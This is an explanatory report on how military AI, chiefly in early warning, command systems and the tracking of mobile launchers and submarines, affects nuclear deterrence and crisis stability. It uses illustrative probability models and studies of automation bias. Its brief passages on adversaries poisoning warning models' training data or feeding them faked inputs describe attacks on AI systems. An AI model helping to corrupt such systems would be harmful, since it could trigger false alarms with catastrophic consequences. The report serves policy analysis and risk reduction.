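# Rules on the Misuse of Military AI and Their Effect on Nuclear Stability

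## What are strategic stability and misuse of military AI?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise objects in satellite images, rank targets, steer aircraft and draft plans. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that all nuclear-armed states had made AI a priority by 2020 (Boulanin, Saalman et al., 2020). Some military uses of AI could make nuclear war more likely, and governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed rules against them, from voluntary declarations to binding bans. Whether such rules would help depends on what keeps nuclear-armed rivals from attacking each other and on which uses of AI should count as misuse.

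### Deterrence and stability

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with more harm than the attacker could accept. Between nuclear-armed states, the threat is credible only if a state would still have weapons to fire back after a surprise attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, list five ways to secure one. A state can build more weapons than an enemy could destroy at once, hide them, keep them moving, or put them in hardened silos. It can also let its forces fire on weaker evidence or on orders from lower in the chain of command. Ellison and colleagues hold that no second strike is invulnerable.

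The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that mutual vulnerability makes nuclear powers' leaders careful, because they know war would ruin them, and that the probability of major war between them therefore "approaches zero". In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) doubts that AI will leave this logic intact, partly because governments understand deterrence differently. Russian doctrine uses the term for continuous military and non-military pressure, in peacetime as well as in war. Washington could therefore mistake a step that Moscow means as a warning for preparation for an attack. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that in May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, and that both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. This fits Waltz's argument only in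 part, since nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting, though fear of them may have helped to end it.

Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for larger or better arsenals. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) divides it into crisis stability, which concerns the incentive to use nuclear weapons first during a confrontation, and arms race stability, which concerns the incentive to build up nuclear forces in peacetime. The same step can strengthen one and weaken the other. For example, a state that adds well-hidden missiles may feel less need to fire early in a crisis, while its rival sees only a growing arsenal and starts building too.

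Governments also dislike depending on an enemy's restraint. Many would rather be able to destroy the enemy's weapons before launch (counterforce) or shoot them down in flight. Ellison and colleagues group both under damage limitation and argue that it undermines stability because it protects one side by weakening the other's second strike.

### The threshold for striking first

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, put this reasoning into a simple model in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960). He gave each side two options, to strike or to wait, and asked how sure a government would have to be of an enemy attack for striking to look better than waiting.

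Suppose that peace costs a state 0, that striking first costs it 60, because some enemy weapons survive and hit back, and that absorbing a first strike costs it 100. The state believes that an attack is coming with probability *q*. If it waits, its expected cost is 100 × *q*. If it strikes, the cost is 60 whatever the enemy had intended. Striking is the cheaper option once 100 × *q* exceeds 60, that is, once *q* exceeds 0.6. Ellsberg called this tipping point the "critical risk". In terms of costs, the general formula is:

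threshold = (cost of striking first − cost of peace) ÷ (cost of absorbing a first strike − cost of peace)

Now suppose that better sensors and software help the state find and destroy most of the enemy's missiles, so that striking first brings a loss of only 20. The threshold falls to 0.2. A government that puts the chance of an attack at only one in four would now do better to strike first. These figures are invented to illustrate which changes are dangerous.

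| Situation | Cost of peace | Cost of striking first | Cost of absorbing a first strike | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0 | 60 | 100 | 0.6 |
| The state improves its counterforce | 0 | 20 | 100 | 0.2 |
| The rival improves its counterforce | 0 | 60 | 150 | 0.4 |
| The state is losing a conventional war | 30 | 60 | 100 | 0.43 |
| The rival's retaliation is certain and complete | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

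Weapons bought by either a state or its rival can lower the state's threshold for striking first. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put fixed, unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles would have made an American first strike much more damaging, but a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed them on the ground. The Soviet Union would then have needed less certainty of an American attack before preferring to strike first, and it would have had more reason to expect one. Ellsberg recommended measures that protect a retaliatory force without making it much better at attacking first, such as missile submarines. If retaliation is certain and complete, a state gains nothing by striking first, even when it is sure that an attack is coming.

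Each government's fear can also increase the other's. If each knows that the other's threshold is low, each has reason to raise its estimate of *q*, which gives the other more reason for alarm. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

The model is limited because nobody can reliably quantify the harm of a nuclear war. Ellison and colleagues quote the retort of another RAND strategist, Alain Enthoven: "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." The model also describes only calculated decisions, and Ellsberg warned that impulsive, badly coordinated or unauthorised acts could defeat deterrence even when the calculation favours waiting. Zatsepina similarly distinguishes three routes to a wider war. In deliberate escalation, a government crosses a line on purpose. In inadvertent escalation, it takes an intentional step without realising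 that the opponent will see it as escalation. Accidental escalation starts with a malfunction or another unplanned event.

### The nuclear order in 2026

SIPRI estimates that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, 4,012 were with missiles and aircraft ready for use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. Russia and the United States hold around 83 per cent of the usable warheads.

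The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five of the nine nuclear-armed countries as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The other four, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, are outside the treaty. The treaty rests on a bargain that other countries forgo nuclear weapons while the five move towards disarmament. That bargain is under strain. The review conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to close without an agreed final document.

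New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It covered deployed long-range weapons but not warheads in storage, short-range weapons or retired stock, as Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*. The two countries' last data exchanges showed a combined 2,893 deployed warheads. The exchanges ended with the treaty, and Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces*, the chapter behind SIPRI's figures, that public debate has lost this source of official data. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in place, but Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian daily Kommersant. By late September, negotiations on a replacement had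 still not begun, and the Kremlin's spokesman complained that they should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

China's arsenal is growing faster than any other. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year before, and that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Even 1,000 warheads by 2030 would be only about a quarter of the current Russian or American stockpile. China may now keep a few warheads on missiles in peacetime, and it is developing an early-warning system. Kristensen and Korda think the combination looks like an attempt to strengthen China's second strike, which in Ellsberg's terms could make a crisis safer. American advocates of a larger arsenal cite the same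 build-up as a reason to deploy more warheads. The build-up could therefore improve crisis stability while weakening arms race stability, as described above.

Diplomacy revived a little on 19 November 2026, when the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They also repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes the absence of any steps towards limiting arsenals, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the leaders set no timetable. None of the declaration's four points, printed in People's Daily's *Full text* (2026), mentions AI.

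### Five kinds of misuse

No treaty defines the misuse of military AI. A workable meaning takes in any military use that is unlawful, inadequately tested or supervised, or likely to raise nuclear risk. Five kinds of conduct fall within it:

1. Delegating launch decisions: a state lets software decide whether to fire nuclear weapons, for instance so that retaliation would follow even if an attack had killed its leaders.
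2. Fielding untested or unsupervised systems: commanders rely on software whose failures nobody has explored, or which nobody is watching.
3. Using AI against another state's nuclear forces, or against its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state warns, orders and restrains those forces.
4. Unlawful targeting: armed forces use AI to attack people or places that the law of armed conflict protects, such as civilians.
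5. Unlawful use against a state's own population: security forces turn military AI on the people they are supposed to protect.

Delegating launch decisions to software affects nuclear stability most clearly, since the software would itself start or continue a nuclear war. Automatic retaliation makes a second strike more certain, which should discourage an attacker, but it also removes the person who might notice that a reported attack was not real.

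AI aimed at nuclear forces or NC3 affects stability just as directly, because it changes the numbers in Ellsberg's formula. It can do so before anyone has built a working weapon. Boulanin and colleagues argue that a state may see a rival's investment in AI, even for non-nuclear purposes, as a future threat to its second strike, and may take risky precautions in response. Su and colleagues add that countries without nuclear weapons can also use such tools, which increases the number of possible attackers.

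The risk from an untested or unsupervised system depends on where it is used. A fault in an early-warning network could cause a false alarm like the one a Soviet system raised in 1983, while a fault in a supply depot would delay deliveries. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in NC3 mainly does support work, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance and running training simulators, but secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

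Unlawful targeting affects nuclear stability only indirectly. A strike that kills many civilians could widen a conventional war between nuclear-armed states, and a state that is losing such a war has less to gain by waiting, as the table shows. The link between domestic repression and nuclear war is even weaker. Matt Korda remarks in SIPRI's release that leaders in authoritarian systems may not receive accurate information in a nuclear crisis. AI that helped entrench such a system might make this worse, but that argument rests on several conjectures. Governments have better reasons to forbid using AI for repression. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that countries at a United Nations meeting in May 2025 welcomed the chance to discuss autonomous weapons in law enforcement as a human rights matter.

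Even the direct kinds of misuse would probably not lead to nuclear use unless other conditions contributed. Boulanin and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use, and considered political tension, poor communication and unclear signals at least as important.

States dispute the label "misuse" partly because they disagree about what the law already requires. Bruun and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether a person must exercise control and judgement over an autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets without further human action after someone activates it. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that the law of armed conflict implies such a duty, while the United States treats control and judgement as useful guidance for obeying the law. Austria could therefore consider an attack illegal that the United States considers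 only unwise.

Whether a state considers a use of military AI to be misuse also depends on its interests. A government that uses AI to track an enemy's missile launchers will call this self-defence, while the enemy will call it preparation for a first strike. The technology alone doesn't determine who is right, because its effect on stability depends on who uses it and how. Boulanin and colleagues expect AI in the hands of a dominant power to weaken stability by endangering a weaker rival's deterrent. If the weaker state used AI to make its own forces harder to destroy, it could restore the balance.

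### In, on and out of the loop

Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* explains three phrases on which much of the argument about human control depends. A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person selects and authorises the action; the US Department of Defense adopted a definition of this kind for weapons in 2012. A human is on the loop when the system can choose and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when nobody supervises the action.

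If the operator does nothing, for example because they are asleep, confused or cut off from communications, a weapon with a human on the loop will still attack, while one with a human in the loop will not.

These phrases fit a single weapon better than a nuclear decision, which involves many people and machines between the first sensor reading and the launch order. A president who personally orders a launch is in the loop, but the president's control may be largely formal if the order rests on a warning that software produced and nobody checked. Such software is a decision-support system, which interprets information or proposes options for a person who decides. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Su and colleagues find broad agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but states have yet to specify which actions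 in this process that covers.

### The forms a rule can take

The requirement that a human authorise any use of nuclear weapons can work very differently depending on the form it takes. As a national policy, it binds one government, which can reverse it. The United States has such a policy, which the Trump administration reaffirmed in May 2026.

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, whether or not it is law. Seven nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control in some wording, and the Arms Control Association calls this "a broad but loose consensus". A state that broke the norm would face criticism, and other states might imitate it, but it would face no legal penalty. Diplomats sometimes try to strengthen a norm with a politically binding agreement, which states promise to follow without being legally bound.

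A treaty legally binds the states that join it and can give them rights to inspect one another. No treaty yet requires human authorisation for nuclear use. Treaties can also end, as New START did, and they leave out whatever the parties could not agree to count.

A technical control is built into the machinery. For example, engineers might leave out any connection through which software could send a launch order, or require codes from two officers before a missile can fire. Such a control works even if an operator wants to break the rule, at least until someone rebuilds the system. But rival governments cannot see it from outside, so it reassures them only if they can check that it exists.

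## How could AI in warning and command systems lead to nuclear use by mistake?

A president who must personally authorise a nuclear launch still depends on other people and machines to report that an attack is under way. A missile fired from Russia or China would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and detection, assessment and briefing use up part of that time. However, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate in some crises. A false warning is most dangerous when leaders have only minutes and are considering launch on warning, which means firing before the reported missiles land.

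### From the sensor to the order

In the American warning system, satellites first detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and radars pick up the missile some minutes later. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes this equipment as semi-automated, meaning that it detects and tracks possible launches while human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks.

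The United States already uses rule-based AI, whose rules programmers write by hand, to merge early-warning data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 officials and experts. The participants thought the government was probably also exploring machine learning, which learns patterns from examples. They could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

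The Pentagon also wants faster tools. Its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology, invited bids until 24 September 2026 for software that merges satellite imagery, radar, video and intelligence reports on space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* allows at most five seconds between the arrival of data and its display, with a goal of two seconds. The alerts must include confidence scores and work with anything from an analyst in the loop to a fully automated workflow. DIU does not describe the product as part of NC3, but in a crisis the product's missile alerts could easily reach the people who advise the president.

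Officers then judge whether the reports amount to an attack. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll described the division of labour before becoming the current head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The US-Canadian command NORAD issues the warnings, US Space Command manages the sensors, and STRATCOM is responsible for assessing missile threats. AI that predicted an enemy's intentions would belong at this step. The workshop participants considered this use risky but did not report that anyone had fielded it.

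STRATCOM has been most open about its ambitions for the briefing stage. Correll's predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Correll listed integrating AI and autonomous systems alongside modernising NC3 at the command's 2026 symposium. In these remarks, neither Cotton nor Correll specified which tasks the software would do.

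The president alone makes the decision, an arrangement that Correll endorsed. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, finds no serious proposal to hand that decision to a computer. The order then passes down a chain of people whose job includes stopping any unauthorized launch. AI might one day help them verify who sent a message. Russia's Perimeter, a Cold War system for passing on launch orders after an attack on the leadership, is the best-known step towards automating this stage.

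Much less is public about Russia and China. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use once Moscow has reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for Russian territory, so the quality of its warning matters. The US Department of Defense's 2025 report on China's military describes Chinese infrared satellites that can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. It also describes Chinese work towards launching on warning. None of this shows that either country uses machine learning in its warning chain. According to the Texas National Security Review article, nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI for any given task in nuclear command.

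Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. This claim is in tension with Cotton's testimony, which Shanahan quotes in the same article, and with the rule-based software already in use. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described AI as already supporting intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. The best-supported reading is that rule-based software merges warning data today and machine learning is entering the surrounding systems, but it is unclear whether machine learning has reached the warning chain itself.

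### The alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command post south of Moscow that received the satellite data. His job was to tell his superiors what the system had detected and whether to believe it; he had no authority to launch anything. He told them the alarm was false.

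Petrov later explained his reasoning to the journalist David Hoffman for *"I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut"* (Washington Post, 1999). He did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Even so, he was partly guessing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

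Popular accounts often overstate Petrov's role by saying that he alone prevented a nuclear war. Officers above him, and finally the Soviet leadership, would still have had to decide how to respond, and they could have waited for radar confirmation. But a confident report of attack would have reached them at a tense moment, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner.

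The Petrov case is often cited as a reason to keep people in the warning chain, and it does support that view. The most useful fact in Petrov's reasoning, the likely size of an American first strike, was not in the satellite data. Agahi argues more generally that software good at detecting launches may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. But Petrov's rule of thumb could also have failed, because an attacker who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before the main strike might well have begun with a few missiles.

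### How much an alarm proves

Even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack in any ordinary hour is one in a million, or a little under 1% a year, and the system detects 99% of attacks. Suppose it also raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 hours without an attack, or about once in 11 years.

Over 100 million such hours there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99. There would also be about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of some 1,099 alarms would be real, so an alarm would mean an attack with a probability of about 9%. The general formula is:

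chance that an alarm is real = (prior × detection rate) ÷ (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

The prior is the chance of an attack in that hour before the alarm sounds.

| Situation | Prior, per hour | False-alarm rate, per hour | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Ordinary hour, better software | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
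| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| Crisis that also causes more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

These numbers are invented, like those in Ellsberg's model above, but the two calculations can be combined. A leader who used the 60% threshold from that model's starting case to decide whether to launch on warning would wait after an alarm in an ordinary hour, even with the better software, but would launch after the same alarm in a crisis.

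The first and third rows assume identical equipment and differ only in the prior, which no sensor measures. Leaders have to estimate it from politics, intelligence and their own fears. If they believe the chance of attack is one in 1,000 when it is really one in a million, they will treat an alarm as 99% certain when it is 91% likely to be false. AI could distort that estimate without affecting the warning system, for instance through an intelligence summary that exaggerates an enemy's preparations. Shanahan worries about this because decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their understanding of events. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

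A crisis can also make false alarms more common. Rivals move forces, hold exercises and jam each other's sensors, which exposes the software to conditions that were rare in its training data. If the false-alarm rate rose a hundredfold, as in the last row, an alarm would again have only about an even chance of being real.

### Two sensors and one model

The usual protection against a false alarm is a second sensor that works on a different physical principle. Sunlight on clouds can trigger a false alarm from an infrared satellite, but it does not produce a radar echo. If a satellite and a radar each raise a false alarm in one of every 100,000 hours, and their errors are independent, both will do so in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. When both report an attack, even in an ordinary hour, the chance that it is real is about 99.99%.

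That calculation no longer holds if one AI model interprets the data from both sensors. Suppose one in ten of the model's false alarms from satellite data coincides with a false alarm from radar data. Joint false alarms then occur once in a million hours, and the chance that an agreed alarm is real falls to about 50%. If the false alarms always coincide, the chance is 9%, the same as with a single sensor, even though the commander would still see two confirmations.

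Such shared mistakes could arise in several ways. The model may have learned what an attack looks like from one set of simulations whose satellite and radar examples share a flaw. It may also classify a faint radar echo as a missile because it has already classified the satellite report as reliable. Or someone may insert false data where the streams are combined.

In November 1979, a training tape simulating a Soviet attack accidentally ended up in a working American warning computer. Officers found the error by checking with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles. The Texas National Security Review article argues that an AI that merged all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, because a realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would report in a real attack. Separately built software for each sensor would help, provided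 that the developers did not train it all on the same simulations. A direct line to the people who can see the raw data would also help.

### Errors that testing may miss

No data exists from a real large nuclear missile attack, so a machine-learning system has to learn from missile tests, space launches, exercises and simulations. In its call for bids, DIU favours suppliers that can generate or use synthetic data. Such data can cover many imagined attacks, but a model trained on it learns the designers' assumptions about how an enemy would behave. It could miss a real attack that differs from the simulated ones, or raise an alarm over a harmless event that resembles them.

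The false-alarm rate is hard to measure for the same reason. By a common statistical rule of thumb, engineers would need about 300,000 hours (34 years) without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one per 100,000 hours. For the better software in the table, they would need more than 340 years. Engineers can replay old sensor recordings through a new model, but the archives cover only the conditions that occurred while the sensors were running. Each substantial software update also weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

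An enemy can search for inputs the designers did not foresee. The workshop participants thought the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, remained high. Shanahan adds that states could use faked video or tailored disinformation to distort the signs that analysts watch for. A state planning an attack would want to hide it, so it would tamper to prevent a warning. A false alarm would better suit a third party that hoped to set two nuclear powers against each other.

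These faults would be easier to catch if an officer could ask the system for its reasons. The Texas National Security Review article explains that this is difficult because a machine-learning model stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot translate into rules. The model can give a statistical account of its conclusion but not a causal one. DIU asks for "transparent reasoning" and a record of where the data came from, which would help an officer trace a bad input. A confidence score is less useful than it looks because, if the model learned from simulations, a score of 95% may mainly reflect how closely the signal resembles a simulated attack.

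### Automation bias

A human check protects against these errors only if the person is willing to reject what the machine reports. Psychologists have tested this most thoroughly in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and others with only the instruments. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, while those without it noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although they had been told that the instruments contradicting it were fully accurate.

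Trained professionals also rely too much on automation. In a flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation Bias*, 1998), 25 experienced airline pilots missed about 55% of the failures that the automation did not flag. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, though the other instruments showed no fire. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. The pilots who felt most accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

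In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied a task closer to military decisions. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, showed them advice attributed to a human or an AI, and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance was greatest among those who knew a little about AI, and it levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Petrov, an engineer who knew his system's weaknesses, fits this pattern, but he is only one case.

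None of these experiments reproduced a nuclear alarm. An officer who knows that a mistake could kill millions may be far more suspicious than a student in a laboratory, and warning crews train for false alarms. But the pilots were also rehearsing a high-stakes situation, and they had working instruments. A president would have only a summary. In the hypothetical, fully automated chain described in the Texas National Security Review article, the system itself would produce that summary.

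Agahi draws a warning from the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, in which American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. She cites the 28 February strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of what can happen when forces do not adequately verify the intelligence behind such assessments. The comparison with nuclear warning is loose, since choosing a target and recognising an attack are different tasks, but both depend on someone having the time and means to check the information.

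### The case for AI in warning

People also cause false alarms and miss things. In 1979 a person put the training tape into the computer, and in 1983 the outcome depended heavily on which officer was on duty. Agahi lists several ways AI could make warning less dependent on luck. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also detect the odd patterns that a failing sensor produces, which matters because technical faults have caused several past alarms. Satellites and radars also collect more data than analysts can examine in a few minutes. Some workshop participants thought that AI might correct for human biases by giving leaders a more balanced analysis.

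With the better software in the table, a false alarm would occur about once in 114 years instead of once in 11, leaving fewer occasions for a fatal mistake. Reliable warning could also calm a government that is tempted to act on weak evidence because it fears missing an attack. But leaders would have good reason to take each alarm more seriously, since the chance that it was real would have risen from 9% to 50%. A mistaken launch would become less likely unless leaders became ten times as willing to fire after a false alarm. They probably would not, but the risk of a mistaken launch would fall by less than the rate of false alarms.

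Supporters also hope that AI will give leaders more time. If software resolved conflicting signals three minutes sooner, a president could spend those minutes questioning the evidence or calling the other side. Whether this would happen depends on the procedures around the software. Several workshop participants feared that rapid analysis would encourage rapid decisions, and Cotton's wish to "accelerate" decision-making could mean either giving leaders more time or having them decide sooner. Rivals might also assume that the faster system was connected to an automatic launch. Shanahan judges that the risks of greatly shortening decision times, or of reducing human involvement in launch decisions, probably outweigh the benefits.

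Governments can gain time without AI, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing the alternatives before adopting it. The most direct alternative would be to rely less on missiles in fixed silos. An enemy could destroy these missiles on the ground, so a president might feel pressed to launch them on warning of an attack. Correll opposes even lowering their alert level. He argues that the silo-based force deters any attack short of a full-scale one, because an enemy would have to strike so many places at once. For those who agree with him, better warning is one of the few remaining ways to make the minutes before a decision less dangerous.

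The argument for AI is strongest where nobody has to act within minutes. One example is predicting which parts of a missile will fail, which the workshop participants thought carried little risk. Software could also help guard weapons against theft or unauthorised use, such as by checking the identity of anyone who seeks access or sends an order. The Texas National Security Review article treats this as a way for AI to strengthen human control. Engineers could design the software to refuse any request it could not verify. A fault would then be more likely to block a legitimate order than to let a false one through, which would make an accidental launch less likely but retaliation less certain.

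## How does AI outside the nuclear chain threaten nuclear forces?

Nuclear retaliation becomes less certain if an enemy can find the weapons or break the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network that would order their use. AI outside any country's warning or launch system could help with both, by searching images for missile trucks or looking for flaws in NC3 software. AI could also affect the nuclear balance during a conventional war. Autonomous weapons may fight faster than leaders can follow, and conventional strikes may hit equipment that also serves nuclear forces, a problem strategists call entanglement.

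### Finding missiles and submarines

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that computers were undermining two of the main ways to protect second-strike forces. Accurate weapons can destroy hardened silos, and better remote sensing can expose forces that rely on hiding.

AI matters most to the search for hidden forces. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how drones might watch the areas where a country drives its mobile launchers, while algorithms combine their video with other intelligence quickly enough to follow the launchers almost in real time. At sea, a navy could place sensors in narrow passages that submarines have to cross, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Software could then suggest where to search and help track a submarine once a sensor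 had detected it. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research programme, collected ocean data to train software that would track better than people do.

States with small arsenals have the most to lose. Gottemoeller (2021), in *The Standstill Conundrum*, points out that some states have managed with few weapons because they were confident they could retaliate. Britain and France built enough to get through Moscow's missile defences without trying to match the Russian arsenal. If sensors everywhere and software to analyse their data made hidden forces easy to detect, a few hundred warheads might no longer seem enough.

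### How many launchers would survive?

Suppose that a state has 100 mobile launchers and that an attacker destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

average number of survivors = 100 × (1 − *p*)

chance that none survives = *p* multiplied by itself 100 times, or *p*^100

At *p* = 0.9, about ten launchers survive on average, and the attacker has about one chance in 38,000 of destroying them all. At *p* = 0.99, one survives on average, and the attacker's chance of destroying them all rises to about 37%. To be 95% sure of destroying every launcher, the attacker would need *p* to be about 0.9995.

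Even an improvement from 0.9 to 0.99 turns a hopeless attack into one that a desperate leader might consider. It also makes missile defence more useful, because a system that ten surviving missiles would overwhelm might stop one. Both changes lower Ellsberg's threshold for a first strike.

The strikes would probably not succeed or fail independently, because the same software would guide them all. A tracking system might have a 90% chance of working perfectly and a 10% chance of failing completely, perhaps because the defender has discovered how it works. Each launcher would still face a 90% chance of destruction, and an average of ten would still survive. But the attacker would now have a 90% chance of destroying all 100 launchers and a 10% chance of facing retaliation from all of them.

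| Case | Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% |
| Independent | 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| Independent | 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Tracking works perfectly (90%) or not at all (10%) | 0.9 overall | 10 | 90% |
| Tracking works well (90%, *p* = 0.99) or badly (10%, *p* = 0.09) | 0.9 overall | 10 | 33% |

The average number of survivors is therefore a poor guide to whether a deterrent is safe. A defender does better to protect its weapons in several unrelated ways, so that one breakthrough cannot expose them all and an attacker would have to defeat every protection at once. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists requirements for such an attack, including destroying all the victim's submarines within minutes of each other and preventing the victim from launching on warning.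 If the attacker had a 37% chance of destroying all the launchers and an independent 50% chance of destroying all the submarines, its chance of doing both would be about 18%. Britain has no second layer, because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines. It may have only one submarine on patrol, so the chance of losing the patrolling force could be the chance that an enemy finds and sinks that one boat.

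### Fear of a capability that may not exist

No defender knows the true value of *p*. Suppose a government thinks *p* is probably 0.9 but sees a one-in-five chance that its rival has secretly reached 0.99. Its estimate of the chance of losing every launcher in an attack then rises from one in 38,000 to about one in 14, even if the rival has built nothing. The rival would struggle to reassure it, because a state that had such a capability would also deny having it.

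The government could respond by building more launchers, but if each had a 99% chance of being destroyed (*p* = 0.99), it would need 1,000 to have ten survivors on average. Preparing to launch on warning or giving local commanders authority to fire would cost far less. Either choice would protect the government's ability to retaliate, but it would also make a launch after a false alarm more likely, even though the threat to the launchers may be imaginary.

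Nuclear forces also take so long to replace that governments have to plan against sensors that don't exist yet. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the US Columbia-class submarine. Construction of the first boat began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy intends to use the class until late in the century. If AI sped up science significantly, a rival might find new weaknesses faster than the navy could correct them.

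Horowitz adds that people tend to overrate a new technology at first and may later trust it too little. During the first phase, both attacker and defender could overestimate the attacker's ability to find launchers. Horowitz expects states that are confident in their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI, which suggests that the danger is greatest from governments that already doubt theirs.

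### Why hiding may still work

Horowitz notes that an attacker who finds a mobile launcher must still send its location to a weapon, which then needs time to arrive while the launcher keeps moving. A launcher travelling at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 20 km after half an hour, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres, though roads and terrain would narrow the search. The attacker could send the weapon updated locations in flight or station armed drones nearby, but it would have to do so for every launcher at once, often over defended territory.

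Underwater drones used to track submarines are small, which limits their power supply, and they cannot easily send back what they detect because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. They must also be quiet enough to avoid detection. Horowitz concludes that even watching British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that a navy would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

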